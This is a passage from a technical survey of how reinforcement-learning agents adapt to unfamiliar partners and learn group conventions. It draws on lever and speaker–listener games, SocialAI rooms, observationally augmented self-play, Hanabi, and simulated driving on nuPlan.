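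The adaptive agent scored more than twice as much with these partners as they scored with one another. It adjusted to them within 50 steps, although nobody had scripted their habits and it had never trained with such partners. This is the study's best evidence that the agent had learned something more general than how to handle scripted partners. However, no people took part, and the learned partners were small programs trained on the same two games.

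### Were the learned partners harder to understand?

The agent's score fell by 7% in the lever game and 27% in the speaker–listener game when it moved from scripted to learned partners. These drops don't necessarily mean that learned habits are about as easy to follow as scripted ones, or that learned signals are much harder to decode.

The second row of the table shows that the learned partners scored only 38.80 with their own training partners in the speaker–listener game, although they were nearly perfect with them in the lever game. Even a listener that had trained with the speaker fell about 11 points short of 50, so a listener new to the speaker's code could hardly be expected to reach it.

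*JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for research on ad hoc teamwork, describes the general problem: a low team score can come from a poor agent or from a weak teammate. The library follows earlier work in dividing the agent's score with each partner by the highest score that any policy could reach with the same partner:

$$\text{normalised score}=\frac{J(\pi,p)}{\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',p)}.$$

Here $J(\pi,p)$ is the average return with a single partner $p$, and $\pi'$ runs over all possible policies.

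Charakorn and colleagues reported raw scores, but their averages allow a rough version of this calculation. With a scripted partner, an agent that knew the order or the code in advance would score 50, and the adaptive agent reached 70% of that in both games. For the learned partners, the best available substitute for this ceiling is the score they reached with their own training partners. The adaptive agent reached 67% of that score in the lever game (32.62 out of 48.75) and 66% in the speaker–listener game (25.63 out of 38.80). Dividing by these ceilings removes most of the difference between the two games and between scripted and learned partners.

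This calculation probably overstates how close the agent comes to the true ceiling. A partner's usual teammate may not be the best possible one, so the true ceiling can be higher than the stand-in but not lower. *JaxAHT*, for example, estimated each ceiling by training specialists for individual partners, but agents trained with a varied group of partners sometimes beat those estimates. The paper suggests that some partners are hard to learn from alone and that practice with others helps.

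This hardly matters in the lever game, where the ceiling is between 48.75 and 50 and the agent's share of it is between 65% and 67%. In the speaker–listener game, the ceiling could be anywhere from 38.80 to 50, so the share could be anywhere from 51% to 66%.

Where it falls in that range depends on what was wrong with the learned pairs. If a speaker sends the same symbol for landmarks 3 and 5, no listener can tell them apart, and the best possible score is 40, for getting four landmarks out of five right. The learned pairs averaged 38.80, which would be consistent with codes that merge two landmarks. If this was the usual flaw, the ceiling was about 40 and the agent reached about 64% of it. But the speakers may have had perfect codes and inaccurate listeners, in which case a better listener could have scored 50.

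The ceiling also depends on which member of the pair the newcomer replaces. If the speaker uses the same symbol for two landmarks, one of the five symbols may go unused, and the listener never learns how to respond to it. A new speaker might find that this symbol happens to send the listener to the missing landmark. The same pair could then have a ceiling of 40 for a new listener and 50 for a new speaker.

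Random guessing scores 10 points. If we subtract these points from both the agent's score and the ceiling, the agent's share of the ceiling falls from 63% with scripted partners to 58% with learned ones in the lever game, and from 62% to 54% in the speaker–listener game. Much of the 27% drop probably reflects flawed codes, but the agent may also have some real difficulty with the learned speakers.

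One likely source of such difficulty is the agent's training. With a scripted speaker, a landmark that scores once for a symbol will always score for that symbol. But if a speaker uses the same symbol for landmarks 3 and 5, the listener may score by choosing 3, then miss with the same choice the next time the symbol arrives. The best response is to keep choosing 3 and be right half the time. An agent that has only met perfect codes has had no reason to learn this, and may take the miss to mean that it was mistaken or that its partner has changed.

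If a mismatch between training and test partners hurts performance, agents should also struggle when the mismatch is reversed. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, using OvercookedV2, a version of Overcooked in which each player sees only part of the kitchen. They trained agents on records of play with learned partners and tested them with scripted ones. Like the agent in the lever game, these agents had to adapt from their recent history alone, without changes to their weights. They often scored below agents that acted at random and did not improve as they gained experience with a partner.

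That result fits the idea that unfamiliarity itself makes a partner hard to work with, whatever the partner's type. The support is weak, though, because agents that hardly adapt at all reveal little about which partners are hard to adapt to. The game also deducts points for wrong deliveries, so an agent that tries to cook and fails can score lower than one that wanders about.

### Rooms with a scripted helper

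In the speaker–listener game, the code changes from one partner to the next but the situation stays the same. A listener can also face the opposite problem, where a word keeps its meaning but the situation is new. In *SocialAI*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2021), a group led from Inria, the French computer science institute, built a series of small worlds that include this problem. They placed a reinforcement-learning agent in a room on an eight-by-eight grid with scripted characters that could talk, move and look around. The agent could move and speak in simple set phrases.

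One room has four doors, a wizard and two guides, one of whom lies. The agent has to greet the wizard politely, find out from him which guide to trust, ask that guide for the right door, and say "Open Sesame" in front of it. In another room, the agent meets one of twelve characters, each of whom gives directions only if the agent approaches in a particular way, such as with a poke or from close by.

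The basic agent left by the correct door 25% of the time in both rooms, the same as choosing at random. An agent that could not perceive the characters did just as well. These agents had found a shortcut like that of the listener that stood in the middle of the landmarks. Asking for directions takes many correct steps before it brings any reward, while guessing a door is rewarded one time in four.

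The researchers then removed the lying guide. An agent with an *exploration bonus*, an extra reward for coming across new things or phrases, now learned to solve the room, which it had failed to do with the liar present. So the agent could learn to approach a character, ask and follow the answer, but not to work out first whose answer to follow.

Kovač and colleagues used a different room to test whether an agent that had learned one side of an interaction could take the other. One player has to leave through one of two locked doors, and the other has to press the switch that unlocks it. Agents trained as the player who leaves became almost perfect in that role. As helpers, they succeeded at most 15% of the time, and mostly by accident, because they still behaved as if they were trying to leave. People who learn a word by hearing it can usually say it too, but these results don't suggest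 that an agent trained only as a listener could speak its partner's code.

### Familiar words at a new door

Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2023), in *The SocialAI School*, made the rooms easier to vary and tested directly whether agents could use a familiar signal in a new situation. The agent can reach a hidden apple by using the right one of two objects, but using the wrong one locks both. Once the agent has made eye contact, a scripted peer points to the right object.

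The agent learned to follow a pointing gesture while training with boxes, switches, levers, generators and marbles that it had to push. It learned to open a door separately, in a room with one door and no peer. The test required both skills at once for the first time, with two doors and a peer who pointed to one of them.

The agent succeeded in 95.2% of episodes in training. With the two doors, it succeeded in 45.2%, about the rate expected from choosing a door at random.

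The result was much the same when the peer spoke. In one version, the peer named the colour of the right object, and the agent reached 95.9% in training. In another, it said "Cold", "Medium", "Warm" or "Hot" as the agent moved about, and the training average was 71.4%. Two of the eight training runs in that version collapsed to zero, so the other six must have averaged about 95%. Neither agent could choose between two doors using the words it had learned.

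The training may have encouraged this failure. The agent had met a door only when it was alone, and that door was always the right one, so going straight to the nearest door and ignoring everything else worked well. A fairer test of the gesture might include some rooms with a peer and only one door. Even so, the agent had seen a peer point to the right object in five different settings and had not learned the general rule of using whatever the peer points at.

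The researchers also turned some of the rooms into text and gave them to six language models. GPT-4 did best. After five worked examples with boxes, it opened the box whose colour the peer had named in 75% of episodes. Its success rate fell to 55% when the worked examples that included a peer showed other objects instead of boxes. With 20 test episodes, that is a drop from 15 successes to 11, which could easily be chance. Language models have improved greatly since 2023, so these figures don't indicate how current ones would perform.

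### Learning a code and understanding a speaker

Kovač and colleagues took the pointing test from research on infants. In a 2005 experiment by Behne and others, an adult showed a child a toy, hid it in one of two boxes and pointed to the right one. Children of 14 months could find the toy. Kovač and colleagues adopt the psychologist Michael Tomasello's explanation, in which the child reasons that the adult is helping and wants the child to attend to that box, so the toy must be inside. The same gesture can mean "look in there" during one game and "put it over there" during another, and the child works out which meaning applies from what they are doing together.

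The meaning of a word depends on context in a similar way. In the SocialAI rooms, "red" can mean that the agent should open the red box or push a marble towards the red generator. The word specifies only the colour, so the listener has to infer the action and the object.

The listener in Charakorn's game only has to work out which landmark each symbol stands for. Its only task is then to choose that landmark, and the reward immediately shows whether the choice was right. The listener does not need to treat the speaker as trying to communicate, and could learn the same code in the same way from a machine that lit one of five lamps. It can still learn a code it has never met before, which the agents in the SocialAI rooms did not need to do. However, the study did not test what the agent would do with a familiar symbol in an unfamiliar task.

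Another of the 2023 experiments comes closer to the question of intention. As before, the peer made eye contact with the agent and then named the colour of the correct object, but it also called out a random colour before making eye contact. Only the later word was meant for the agent. With two objects in the room, the earlier word was correct half the time, which made it hard to dismiss as noise. Agents that had mastered the version without the random colours did not master this one, although they only needed to ignore anything the peer said before eye contact. Kovač and colleagues deliberately used scripted peers throughout so that they could study one social ability at a time.

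## Joining a group that already has a traffic rule or a language

The agent in the lever game learned its partner's order by pulling wrong levers, and it lost one point for each mistake. A car that learned this way would have to crash to find out which side of the road to drive on. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore studied a newcomer that cannot practise with the group it will join. It can train with simulated partners without limit, and it has a small set of recorded actions from the real group. Its policy then has to work from the first meeting.

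### Self-play with a few examples

Each record pairs a situation with what a member of the group did in it. A few records leave most situations uncovered, so the researchers also assume that the group is playing some equilibrium. This assumption rules out most guesses about what members do in the other situations. A newcomer who sees one local driver keep right can expect the others to keep right too, because a lone left-hand driver would gain by switching.

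In a small game, the newcomer could list every equilibrium and choose the one that fits the records best. Larger games have too many to list. Lerer and Peysakhovich propose *observationally augmented self-play* (OSP), in which self-play finds an equilibrium and the records influence which one it finds. Each simulated agent $i$ learns by reducing the loss

$$\text{loss}_i=G_i+\lambda\sum_{(s,a)\in D_i}\log\frac{1}{\pi_i(a\mid s)}.$$

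The first term, $G_i$, is the policy-gradient loss. It is an estimate of the reward with the sign reversed, so reducing it means earning more with the simulated partners. The sum runs over $D_i$, the recorded situations $s$ and actions $a$ of the group member in agent $i$'s position. It penalises the agent for giving a recorded action a low probability $\pi_i(a\mid s)$. With the weight $\lambda$ at 1, as in the experiments, a record adds 0.69 to the loss if the policy gives its action a probability of 0.5, and only 0.01 if the probability is 0.99. (The paper prints the logarithm of the probability itself, which would discourage imitation, so its sign is probably a misprint.)

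The simulated partners learn from records in the same way, so the whole simulated group moves towards the real group's convention. The newcomer then practises with partners similar to those it will later join.

Forcing agents to match records can also create stable outcomes that the real game does not have. Suppose five agents each choose A or B and earn a point for every other agent that makes the same choice. The only stable outcomes are all A or all B. If the training program makes one agent always choose A, the other four can settle on B, and the group stays split. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest lowering $\lambda$ towards zero during training to prevent this, although a constant $\lambda$ did not cause this problem in their experiments.

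### What the theorem guarantees

The paper also proves a theorem about a simpler way of learning. Two players take turns switching to the best response to the other's current policy until neither changes. The convention they reach depends on their starting policy, and the *basin of attraction* of a convention is the set of starting policies that lead to it. The program uses the records only to set the starting policy, replacing the random starting action with the recorded one wherever a record shows what the group does.

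Suppose two drivers use a road with five stretches. Changing sides carries such a large penalty that the best response to any driver is to stay on whichever side that driver uses more. If the starting policy picks a side at random for each stretch, the pair ends up on the right half the time. Now suppose the locals keep right and a record shows this for one stretch. The policy still picks sides at random for the other four, and the pair ends up on the right if it picks right for at least two of them, which has a probability of 11/16, or 69%. Records for two stretches raise the probability to 88%, and records for three guarantee that the pair ends up on the right.

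The theorem covers games with *strategic complements*, where if one player moves closer to a convention, the other's best response moves closer too or stays at the same distance. Every starting policy that would have led to the group's convention without the records still leads there once the program adds them. At least one possible record also makes some starting policies that would have led elsewhere lead to the group's convention. The proof assumes that the turn-taking always settles down, that the conventions involve no random choices, and that the records come from a true equilibrium and so contain no mistakes.

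The theorem does not establish how much a record helps, and some records may not help at all. It also does not apply to OSP itself, which adjusts neural networks in small steps instead of computing complete best responses. The evidence for OSP therefore comes from three experiments.

### Twenty observations of traffic

In the traffic game, ten agents move on a grid and see only their immediate surroundings and the position of their goal. An agent earns 1 point for reaching its goal and is then given a new goal. It loses 0.1 points for hitting a wall and 5 points for colliding with another agent. Agents that faced the full collision penalty from the start could get stuck in a policy of never moving, so the researchers raised the penalty gradually over the first 400,000 of 800,000 training episodes.

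Twenty self-play runs produced two incompatible conventions, driving on the left and driving on the right. The researchers then placed one newcomer among nine drivers from an established group. Using OSP and 20 recorded actions, two from each of the group's ten original drivers, the newcomer learned to drive on the group's side. Imitation alone could not produce a good driver from the same 20 actions.

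OSP needs the records only to choose between two conventions, and a single informative record could be enough. The newcomer learns everything else in the simulator. An agent that only imitates must also learn from the records how to reach a goal and avoid other cars, and 20 actions cover very few of the situations it will meet.

### Why speaking is easier to imitate than listening

The second experiment used the speaker–listener task from which Charakorn and colleagues later developed their game. In the original task, the listener has to move to one of three landmarks instead of just picking it. The speaker has 20 symbols and needs a different one for each landmark, so there are $20\cdot19\cdot18=6{,}840$ possible codes. Speakers and listeners from separate self-play runs scored poorly together.

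A new speaker could learn the group's code by imitation alone, because its whole policy is to match three landmarks to three symbols, and one example of each match is enough. If each example showed a landmark chosen at random, a newcomer would need 5.5 examples on average to see all three.

With fewer than 1,024 recorded actions, a new listener trained by imitation scored too low to fit on the researchers' graph. A listener has to know how to move from any position towards any landmark, but each recorded movement shows only what to do in one position. If the listener drifts off course, it may reach positions that are not in the records and make more mistakes. OSP needed far fewer records because the listener could learn to navigate in self-play and use the records to learn which landmark each symbol meant.

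### Learning to hunt from a few hunters

In the traffic and language experiments, all the conventions were about equally good. The third experiment used a version of the *Stag Hunt*, a game in which one convention is better but riskier. Two agents move around an eight-by-eight grid with two plants and a stag. An agent that steps on a plant earns 1. If both agents step on the stag at the same moment, each earns 5, but an agent that steps on it alone earns nothing.

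Suppose the stag and a plant take equally long to reach. Going for the stag gives an average reward of $5q$, where $q$ is the probability that the partner arrives at the same moment, so it beats the plant only if $q$ is above 0.2. Agents at the start of training move almost at random and rarely arrive together, so they learn to collect plants, which makes hunting even less worthwhile for their partners. In the experiment, ordinary self-play never led to joint hunting.

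Lerer and Peysakhovich had to change the training rewards to obtain a group of hunters. Plants gave no reward, and reaching the stag alone gave 0.1. They then trained newcomers under the original rewards, with records of the hunters' actions. With a moderate number of records, the newcomers often learned to hunt. They scored higher than pairs that had trained together in ordinary self-play, and almost as high as two of the original hunters. The records made the simulated partner more likely to go for the stag, and once it did so often enough, hunting became the more rewarding choice for the newcomer.

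### Actions without their situations

OSP requires a record of both what a group member did and the situation it was in. Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2020) point out in *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* that the situation can be hard to record. For a driver, it might include the view in the mirrors and even mental workload. A French driver in England can notice that everyone keeps left without any of this information.

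The newcomer's training also uses a collection of the group's actions without the matching situations. A second network, the *discriminator*, learns to tell these actions from the newcomer's, while the newcomer learns to make its actions harder to distinguish from the group's. In the code with 20 symbols, knowing only which three symbols the group uses would cut the possible codes from 6,840 to 6. Two examples, each linking a different symbol to its landmark, would then determine the whole code.

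Tucker and colleagues tested the method in a simpler game, in which a speaker guided a listener to a fixed target. The newcomer had 4,096 messages without situations and up to six complete examples, each pairing a message with its situation. With two, three or four complete examples, it worked significantly better with members of the established pair than newcomers trained by OSP or imitation did. With none or one, it could not match the messages to the right situations. A network that had to adopt another network's code for images of handwritten digits had the same problem. It reproduced the overall shape of the code but matched the parts to the wrong digits until it had eight complete examples.

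### The Cooperative Language Acquisition Problem

In *Learning Translations*, Cope and McBurney turned the language case into a general challenge called the *Cooperative Language Acquisition Problem*. A team of trained agents solves a task by exchanging messages whose meanings arose during training. A new agent, the *joiner*, has to replace one of them. It may practise the task in a simulator, but not with the team, because that could disrupt the team's work. It also has records of the team's exchanges, each containing what the speaker observed, the message it sent, what the listener observed and what the listener then did.

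The simpler of their two methods is imitation. One part of the joiner learns to predict the message from the speaker's observation, and another learns to predict the listener's action from its observation and the message. The other method first trains the joiner in a different language and then teaches it to translate:

1. The program trains a new team from scratch in the simulator. This team learns the task and invents its own code.
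2. For every recorded message, the program gives the speaker's observation to an agent from the new team and notes which message this agent would have sent.
3. From these pairs of messages, it trains one translator for incoming messages and another for outgoing ones.

Suppose that a recorded speaker saw a goal in the north and sent symbol 7, while the newly trained agent would have sent symbol 2. The joiner learns to treat an incoming 7 as a 2 and then drives north, as it did in training. Its behaviour in the team follows two rules,

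$$a=\pi^e\!\left(o,\tau^r(m)\right),\qquad m_{\text{out}}=\tau^s\!\left(o,\pi^c(o)\right).$$

In the first, the incoming translator $\tau^r$ turns a message $m$ into the joiner's own code, and the policy $\pi^e$ uses the translated message and the joiner's observation $o$ to choose an action $a$. In the second, $\pi^c$ produces a message in the joiner's own code, and the outgoing translator $\tau^s$ turns it into the team's code. Both translators also use the observation, though the formula omits it for $\tau^r$. They need not be inverses, since a team can use different codes for incoming and outgoing messages.

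Both this method and OSP use the simulator to teach general skills and the records to teach the group's convention. But OSP has to repeat self-play for each new group, whereas with this method a joiner that has already learned the task could keep its skills and learn new translators.

### When the records leave out part of the world

Cope and McBurney compared the methods in two games. In the first, three agents move around a grid towards separate goals. Each agent can see its own goal only from within one square, but it knows roughly where another agent's goal is and can send a message. With records from 100 episodes, both methods produced joiners that did as well as the agents they replaced.

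The researchers then kept only records in which the agent to be replaced was in the first two columns of the grid. The imitator's performance fell sharply, but the translator's did not, because the translator had already visited the other columns during training and needed the records only to learn the code.

The second game has two cars that steer and accelerate in open space. Each car has one of eight possible goals, and only the other car knows which. Translation worked better than imitation with few recorded episodes, but imitation overtook it as the number grew towards 1,000. This changed when the researchers added a pit in the middle with a large penalty for entering it. Trained drivers avoid the pit, so their records contain little about how to get out. Even with 1,000 episodes, imitators lost a large share of their score, while translators lost little.

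In an earlier paper, *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020) trained agents to describe objects and pictures, with English captions for the pictures. Agents did better if they learned from examples before self-play rather than after it. In a small case with ten words and ten meanings, agents that had first invented a code through self-play corrected the words in the examples but kept their old meanings for the others, so several words could end up with the same meaning. Agents that saw the examples first could use self-play to find distinct meanings for the remaining words.

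Translation avoids part of this problem by keeping the invented code and adding a dictionary, but the dictionary is learned only from examples. If the examples never show the signal for one of the eight goals, nothing in the translator's training makes it assign the unused symbol to that goal. Self-play after training on the examples can fill such gaps, though Lowe and colleagues found that it also tends to make agents drift away from the target language. They got better results in the picture game by alternating between self-play and training on examples.

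### A user who played both sides

Cope and McBurney also tried their methods on records of a person playing. In the preprint of *Learning Translations* (2024), one user controlled both cars at once, with the game slowed to two frames per second. This gave 70 episodes, which the researchers doubled by swapping the cars' roles. The records contained no messages, so the researchers added them as if each car had been following the other's orders. If a car turned clockwise, they added "Turn Clockwise" as the message it had received.

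The user then drove one car towards a goal that only the artificial partner knew. The partner switched at random among a translator, an imitator and an agent that sent random messages, and the user was not told which one was playing. Only the translator helped the user reach the goal faster. The imitator's messages were no more useful than random ones.

This shows that the method can learn from human steering and produce useful instructions. It is weak evidence that the method could join a human language community, because the researchers wrote the messages into the records themselves and chose phrases that any English speaker would understand. They also seem to have been the players.

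### Groups without a single convention

All these methods assume that the group has a stable convention to learn, and Lerer and Peysakhovich say so explicitly. *Joining the Conversation* (2023), an earlier statement of the language problem, assumes that all members of the community can already cooperate through a shared language. Cope and McBurney used small teams and complete, error-free records, and name both as limits of their work.

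Records from groups with different conventions can cancel each other out. If a dataset mixes equal numbers of drivers from London and Paris and does not label which city each record comes from, the best prediction under OSP's imitation term is a 50% chance each of left and right. Self-play may still settle on one side, but the records no longer help it choose the side used by the group the newcomer will join.

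People also change their conventions as they get to know each other. Tucker and colleagues cite experiments in which strangers repeatedly described the same objects to each other. Their descriptions became shorter and more efficient, but less useful with anyone else. A newcomer who learned from the end of such a conversation would pick up phrases that a new partner might not understand.

A group can also change its convention. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) describes a population of 24 language-model agents that had agreed on a name. Six agents, or 25%, committed to a different name, and after 162 interactions the new name had replaced the old one. The paper also gives 25% as the critical mass for people, although the share needed in its artificial populations varied with the model. A newcomer that relied on records from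 before the change would learn the abandoned name.

Records show which convention a group follows, but not which others it could follow. For example, a newcomer trained by OSP to match a group of plant collectors would have no reason to find out whether they could hunt. Sriraman and colleagues trained agents with partners that could each adapt to some conventions but not all. To score well, an agent had to test what its partner could do and then steer it towards the best convention it could follow. These agents did better than earlier methods with new partners that could follow several conventions, though all the partners were artificial.

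### Later tests with human records

In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) object that methods which look for the equilibrium people play rely on strong assumptions about human behaviour. They propose training a model of people, including their mistakes, and then training a partner for that model. The human model starts with the weights of a self-play agent, so it needs less data because it only has to learn how people differ from that agent. This improved cooperation in their tests, but the tests used simulated people.

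In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested an agent with people in the card game Hanabi, where the highest score is 25. They expected observationally augmented self-play (OSP) to have trouble with pooled records from players of very different skill. They instead used about 240,000 recorded games to model players at several skill levels, and trained the agent to work with all of them. The agent averaged 17.18 points with 56 people it had not played with before, while human experts averaged 14.54 with the same people.

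The experts scored 23.14 with other experts and 9.12 with beginners. The beginners' lack of skill explains some of this gap, but probably not all of it, since the agent averaged 14.47 with the same beginners. The researchers note that experts share a few well-known sets of conventions, which other players may not know. But with only 17 beginners, the difference between the agent and the experts could be due to chance.

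Small sets of human records have been less useful in Hanabi than 20 observations were for OSP in traffic. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) released 3,079 human games, 1,858 of them for two players, and tested agents by pairing them with human proxies. In the two-player game, imitation alone scored 2.12 and self-play alone scored 10.16. A method closely related to OSP, which penalises self-play for moving away from the imitator's policy, scored 12.76. An agent trained as a partner for the imitator scored 19.41, but another agent trained without human data scored 21.04.

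One reason may be that the traffic records only had to distinguish left from right, while Hanabi players use many conventions together. The players in this dataset all used the H-Group Conventions, but Dizdarević and colleagues stress that these are not a single strategy. Players learn different parts of the collection and combine them within a game. More data does help. The human proxies, trained with the same combination of imitation and self-play on 101,096 two-player games, averaged 22.76 with one another. Researchers have also combined imitation and self-play using records of human driving.

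## Simulated traffic with scripted and learned drivers

The newcomer in the small traffic game only had to learn which side of the road its group used. A self-driving car on real roads must also adapt to how closely people follow one another, when they give way and how they merge, and a mistake can injure someone. Developers therefore test driving software in simulation first, where the results depend partly on how the simulated road users behave.

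Much of this work uses nuPlan, a benchmark built from about 1,300 hours of recorded driving. A *planner*, the program that decides where a car goes, takes over one of the recorded cars for a 15-second scene. It scores up to 100 points for progress, comfort and staying clear of imminent collisions, but scores 0 for the scene if it causes a crash or leaves the road.

### Three kinds of simulated road user

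The simplest way to simulate traffic is to replay the recorded movements of other road users. The movements are realistic, but the replayed drivers can't react. If the planner stops the test car at a junction it drove through in the recording, the car behind may hit it. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,636 scenes in which the test car leaves its recorded path and the others should respond. With replayed traffic, the test car was involved in a collision in 83% of these scenes.

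Planners can also learn bad habits from replays. Another driver may have left a gap because the driver the planner replaces was about to change lanes, and in a replay that gap opens whatever the planner does. *DriveMLP* (2026) suggests that planners trained by imitation come to rely on such patterns. Two of them scored about 7 points lower when the traffic reacted to them instead of replaying recorded movements.

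Most tests with reactive traffic use a scripted driver called the *Intelligent Driver Model* (IDM), which dates from 2000. It controls only a car's acceleration. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, give a rule equivalent to

$$\text{acceleration}=a-a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta}-a\,(s^*/s)^2.$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ is its preferred speed on an empty road, $a$ is its maximum acceleration and $s$ is the gap to the car ahead. The desired gap $s^*$ grows with the car's speed and with how fast it is closing on the car ahead. The exponent $\delta$, often 4, controls how the car's acceleration falls as its speed approaches $v_0$.

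On an empty road, a car driving at half its preferred speed accelerates at 94% of $a$. At the same speed but with exactly the desired gap ahead, it brakes very gently, at $a/16$. If another car then cuts in and halves the gap, the first car brakes at about three times $a$.

The rule accounts for no traffic except the car ahead. In nuPlan, IDM cars follow the middle of their lane and ignore cars in neighbouring lanes, including one that is trying to merge. The IDM car reacts only once the merging car is in its lane, and may then brake hard. Pedestrians and cyclists don't react at all. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the benchmark, explains that their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model.

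The third kind of road user is a human proxy, a model that has learned to imitate recorded drivers. One widely used example, SMART, works like a language model but predicts movements instead of words. Every half second, it chooses each car's next movement from a list of 1,024. Over eight seconds, SMART cars strayed an average of 0.75 metres from the real drivers' paths, compared with 9.6 metres for IDM cars.

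A model can follow recorded paths closely and still react poorly to other cars. In the scenes that Zhang and colleagues collected, replayed cars caused 0.98 collisions per scene with the test car, while cars controlled by the SMART model caused 0.14. The CTG model stayed closer to the recordings than the MTR model but caused 0.62 collisions per scene, compared with 0.15 for MTR. When SMART also controlled the test car, collisions fell to about 0.01 per scene. This resembles the gap between self-play and cross-play, because a model that moves every car can coordinate them all. But some of the difference arose because the test car's path, when SMART wasn't controlling it, had been chosen to cause conflict.

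### The same planners in different traffic

Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, tested 13 planners in IDM traffic and again in SMART traffic. The paper counts 14 because it includes the recorded human driver's path. On the standard set of 1,090 scenes, 12 planners scored lower in SMART traffic, by 2 to 8 points, and one scored the same. On 280 harder scenes, 11 scored lower, one scored the same and one scored one point higher.

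The researchers conclude that IDM traffic makes planners look better than they are, because it leaves large gaps and gives way early. But it can also make them look worse. In some scenes with lane changes or turns, planners scored higher in SMART traffic, because SMART cars respond to a car in the next lane. A planner that itself followed IDM gained the most, about 12 points. When both the planner and the traffic follow IDM, neither responds to the other until they are in the same lane.

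The rankings changed less than the scores. On the standard scenes, three planners tied for first at 93 points in IDM traffic. In SMART traffic, one of them, *CaRL* (2025), led with 90 and the other two scored 89. *CaRL*, which was trained by reinforcement learning in simulated traffic, also led on the harder scenes in both kinds of traffic.

The rankings changed greatly only for lane changes in dense traffic. The planner that follows IDM rose from fourth place to first, although its score fell from 63 to 53. Two imitation planners fell from 61 to 0, and CaRL, which had trained among IDM cars, fell from 66 to 29. The simpler planners could at least stay in their lane when changing was impossible. There were only ten scenes at this density, so a single failure could lower a planner's score by as much as 10 points.

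A second comparison points in a different direction. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, replaced IDM with another learned traffic model and tested eight planners. The rule-based planners and a partly rule-based one scored lower, but four of the five learned planners scored higher. These are results from both studies on the harder scenes:

| Who drove the test car | Hagedorn: IDM traffic | Hagedorn: SMART traffic | Peng: IDM traffic | Peng: learned traffic |
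|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 76 | 74 | 75 | 67 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules and learning) | 76 | 72 | 76 | 67 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 68 | 63 | 69 | 76 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 59 | 58 | 60 | 73 |
| Recorded human path | 69 | 64 | 69 | 86 |

The two studies agree to within about a point in IDM traffic, so the learned traffic models must account for most of the disagreement. PDM-Closed beats the Diffusion Planner by 11 points in SMART traffic but loses to it by 9 in the other learned traffic.

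The last row, for a car that repeats its recorded path, suggests a reason. This car does not react to the traffic, so its score shows how far the traffic differs from the recording. It lost 5 points in SMART traffic and gained 17 in Peng and colleagues' traffic. Their model controlled only the cars that interact most with the test car, and the rest were replayed, which probably kept the scene close to the original. That would favour planners trained to imitate the recorded driver.

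The scoring may also contribute. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) points out that some measures compare the car with the recorded human driver. As traffic becomes more reactive, the human's path becomes harder to follow, and a planner that drives well can still lose points for leaving it.

Collision rates in learned traffic vary between traffic models and test set-ups, so learned traffic is not a single standard. *AutoWorld* (2026) measured rates of 10% with its own traffic model and 35% with one called Nexus, using a rule-based planner to drive the test car. Peng and colleagues, who based their model on Nexus, had measured less than 2% for Nexus in their own set-up.

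### Self-play tied to human driving

Simulated traffic can also train a driver. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, warn that agents trained through self-play may choose the wrong side of the road or pass much closer to other cars than people would find comfortable, because they have trained only with copies of themselves.

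Their remedy starts with a model that imitates 30 minutes of recorded driving. This model then stays fixed while a new agent learns through self-play by reducing

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}+\lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi).$$

The first term is the usual PPO loss, with a single reward of 1 point for reaching a goal. The second is a penalty that measures how far the agent's action probabilities $\pi$ are from the imitation model's probabilities $\tau$. If the model gives way 80% of the time in some situation and the agent does the same, the penalty is 0. If the agent gives way only 10% of the time, the penalty is about 1.4. The weight $\lambda$ was only 0.06, so the agent could still depart from the model where the model drove badly.

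Observationally augmented self-play, described earlier, applies its penalty only in recorded situations. Here the imitation model makes a prediction for any situation the agent gets into, though the prediction may be poor if the recordings contain nothing similar.

The researchers tested the agents in 10,000 new scenes, first with copies of themselves and then among replayed drivers:

| Training | Collisions with copies | Collisions among replayed drivers | Goals reached among replayed drivers |
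|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 8.9% | 27.3% | 67% |
| Self-play tied to human driving | 6.4% | 14.7% | 76% |
| Imitation alone | 14.1% | 14.4% | 44% |

The human data roughly halved collisions with replayed drivers. The combined agent crashed about as often as the pure imitator but reached its goal far more often. Some of these crashes were unavoidable, because a replayed car will drive into anything in its way.

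*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea again with about 140 times as much self-play and counted the collisions that the agent caused. An agent trained by self-play alone caused collisions in 2.1% of scenes. Adding 30 minutes of human driving data cut this to 0.7%, while an imitation model trained on 52 days of driving caused them in 1.6%. The share of collisions with an impact above 15 miles per hour also fell, from 23% to 2%.

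However, overall success hardly changed. Agents reached their goal without colliding or leaving the road in about 97% of scenes with or without the human data, partly because the agents with human data left the road more often (1.4% against 0.6%). They also drove more slowly, taking 6.4 seconds per scene instead of 3.8. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a similar method but ties self-play to a large model of human driving instead of a small one.

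These tests provide little evidence about which side of the road an agent would choose. Each car's starting position and goal come from the recording, and a scene lasts only nine seconds, so the agent's start and goal are usually both on the correct side. The human data mainly changed how fast the agents drove, how much distance they kept and when they gave way.

Agents can also adapt to the replays themselves. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some agents directly among replayed drivers. These agents caused collisions in only 0.2% to 0.3% of scenes with replayed drivers, but in 0.8% to 1.2% of scenes with copies of themselves. An agent may score well among replayed drivers partly because it has learned that they never react.

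### Self-play without human data

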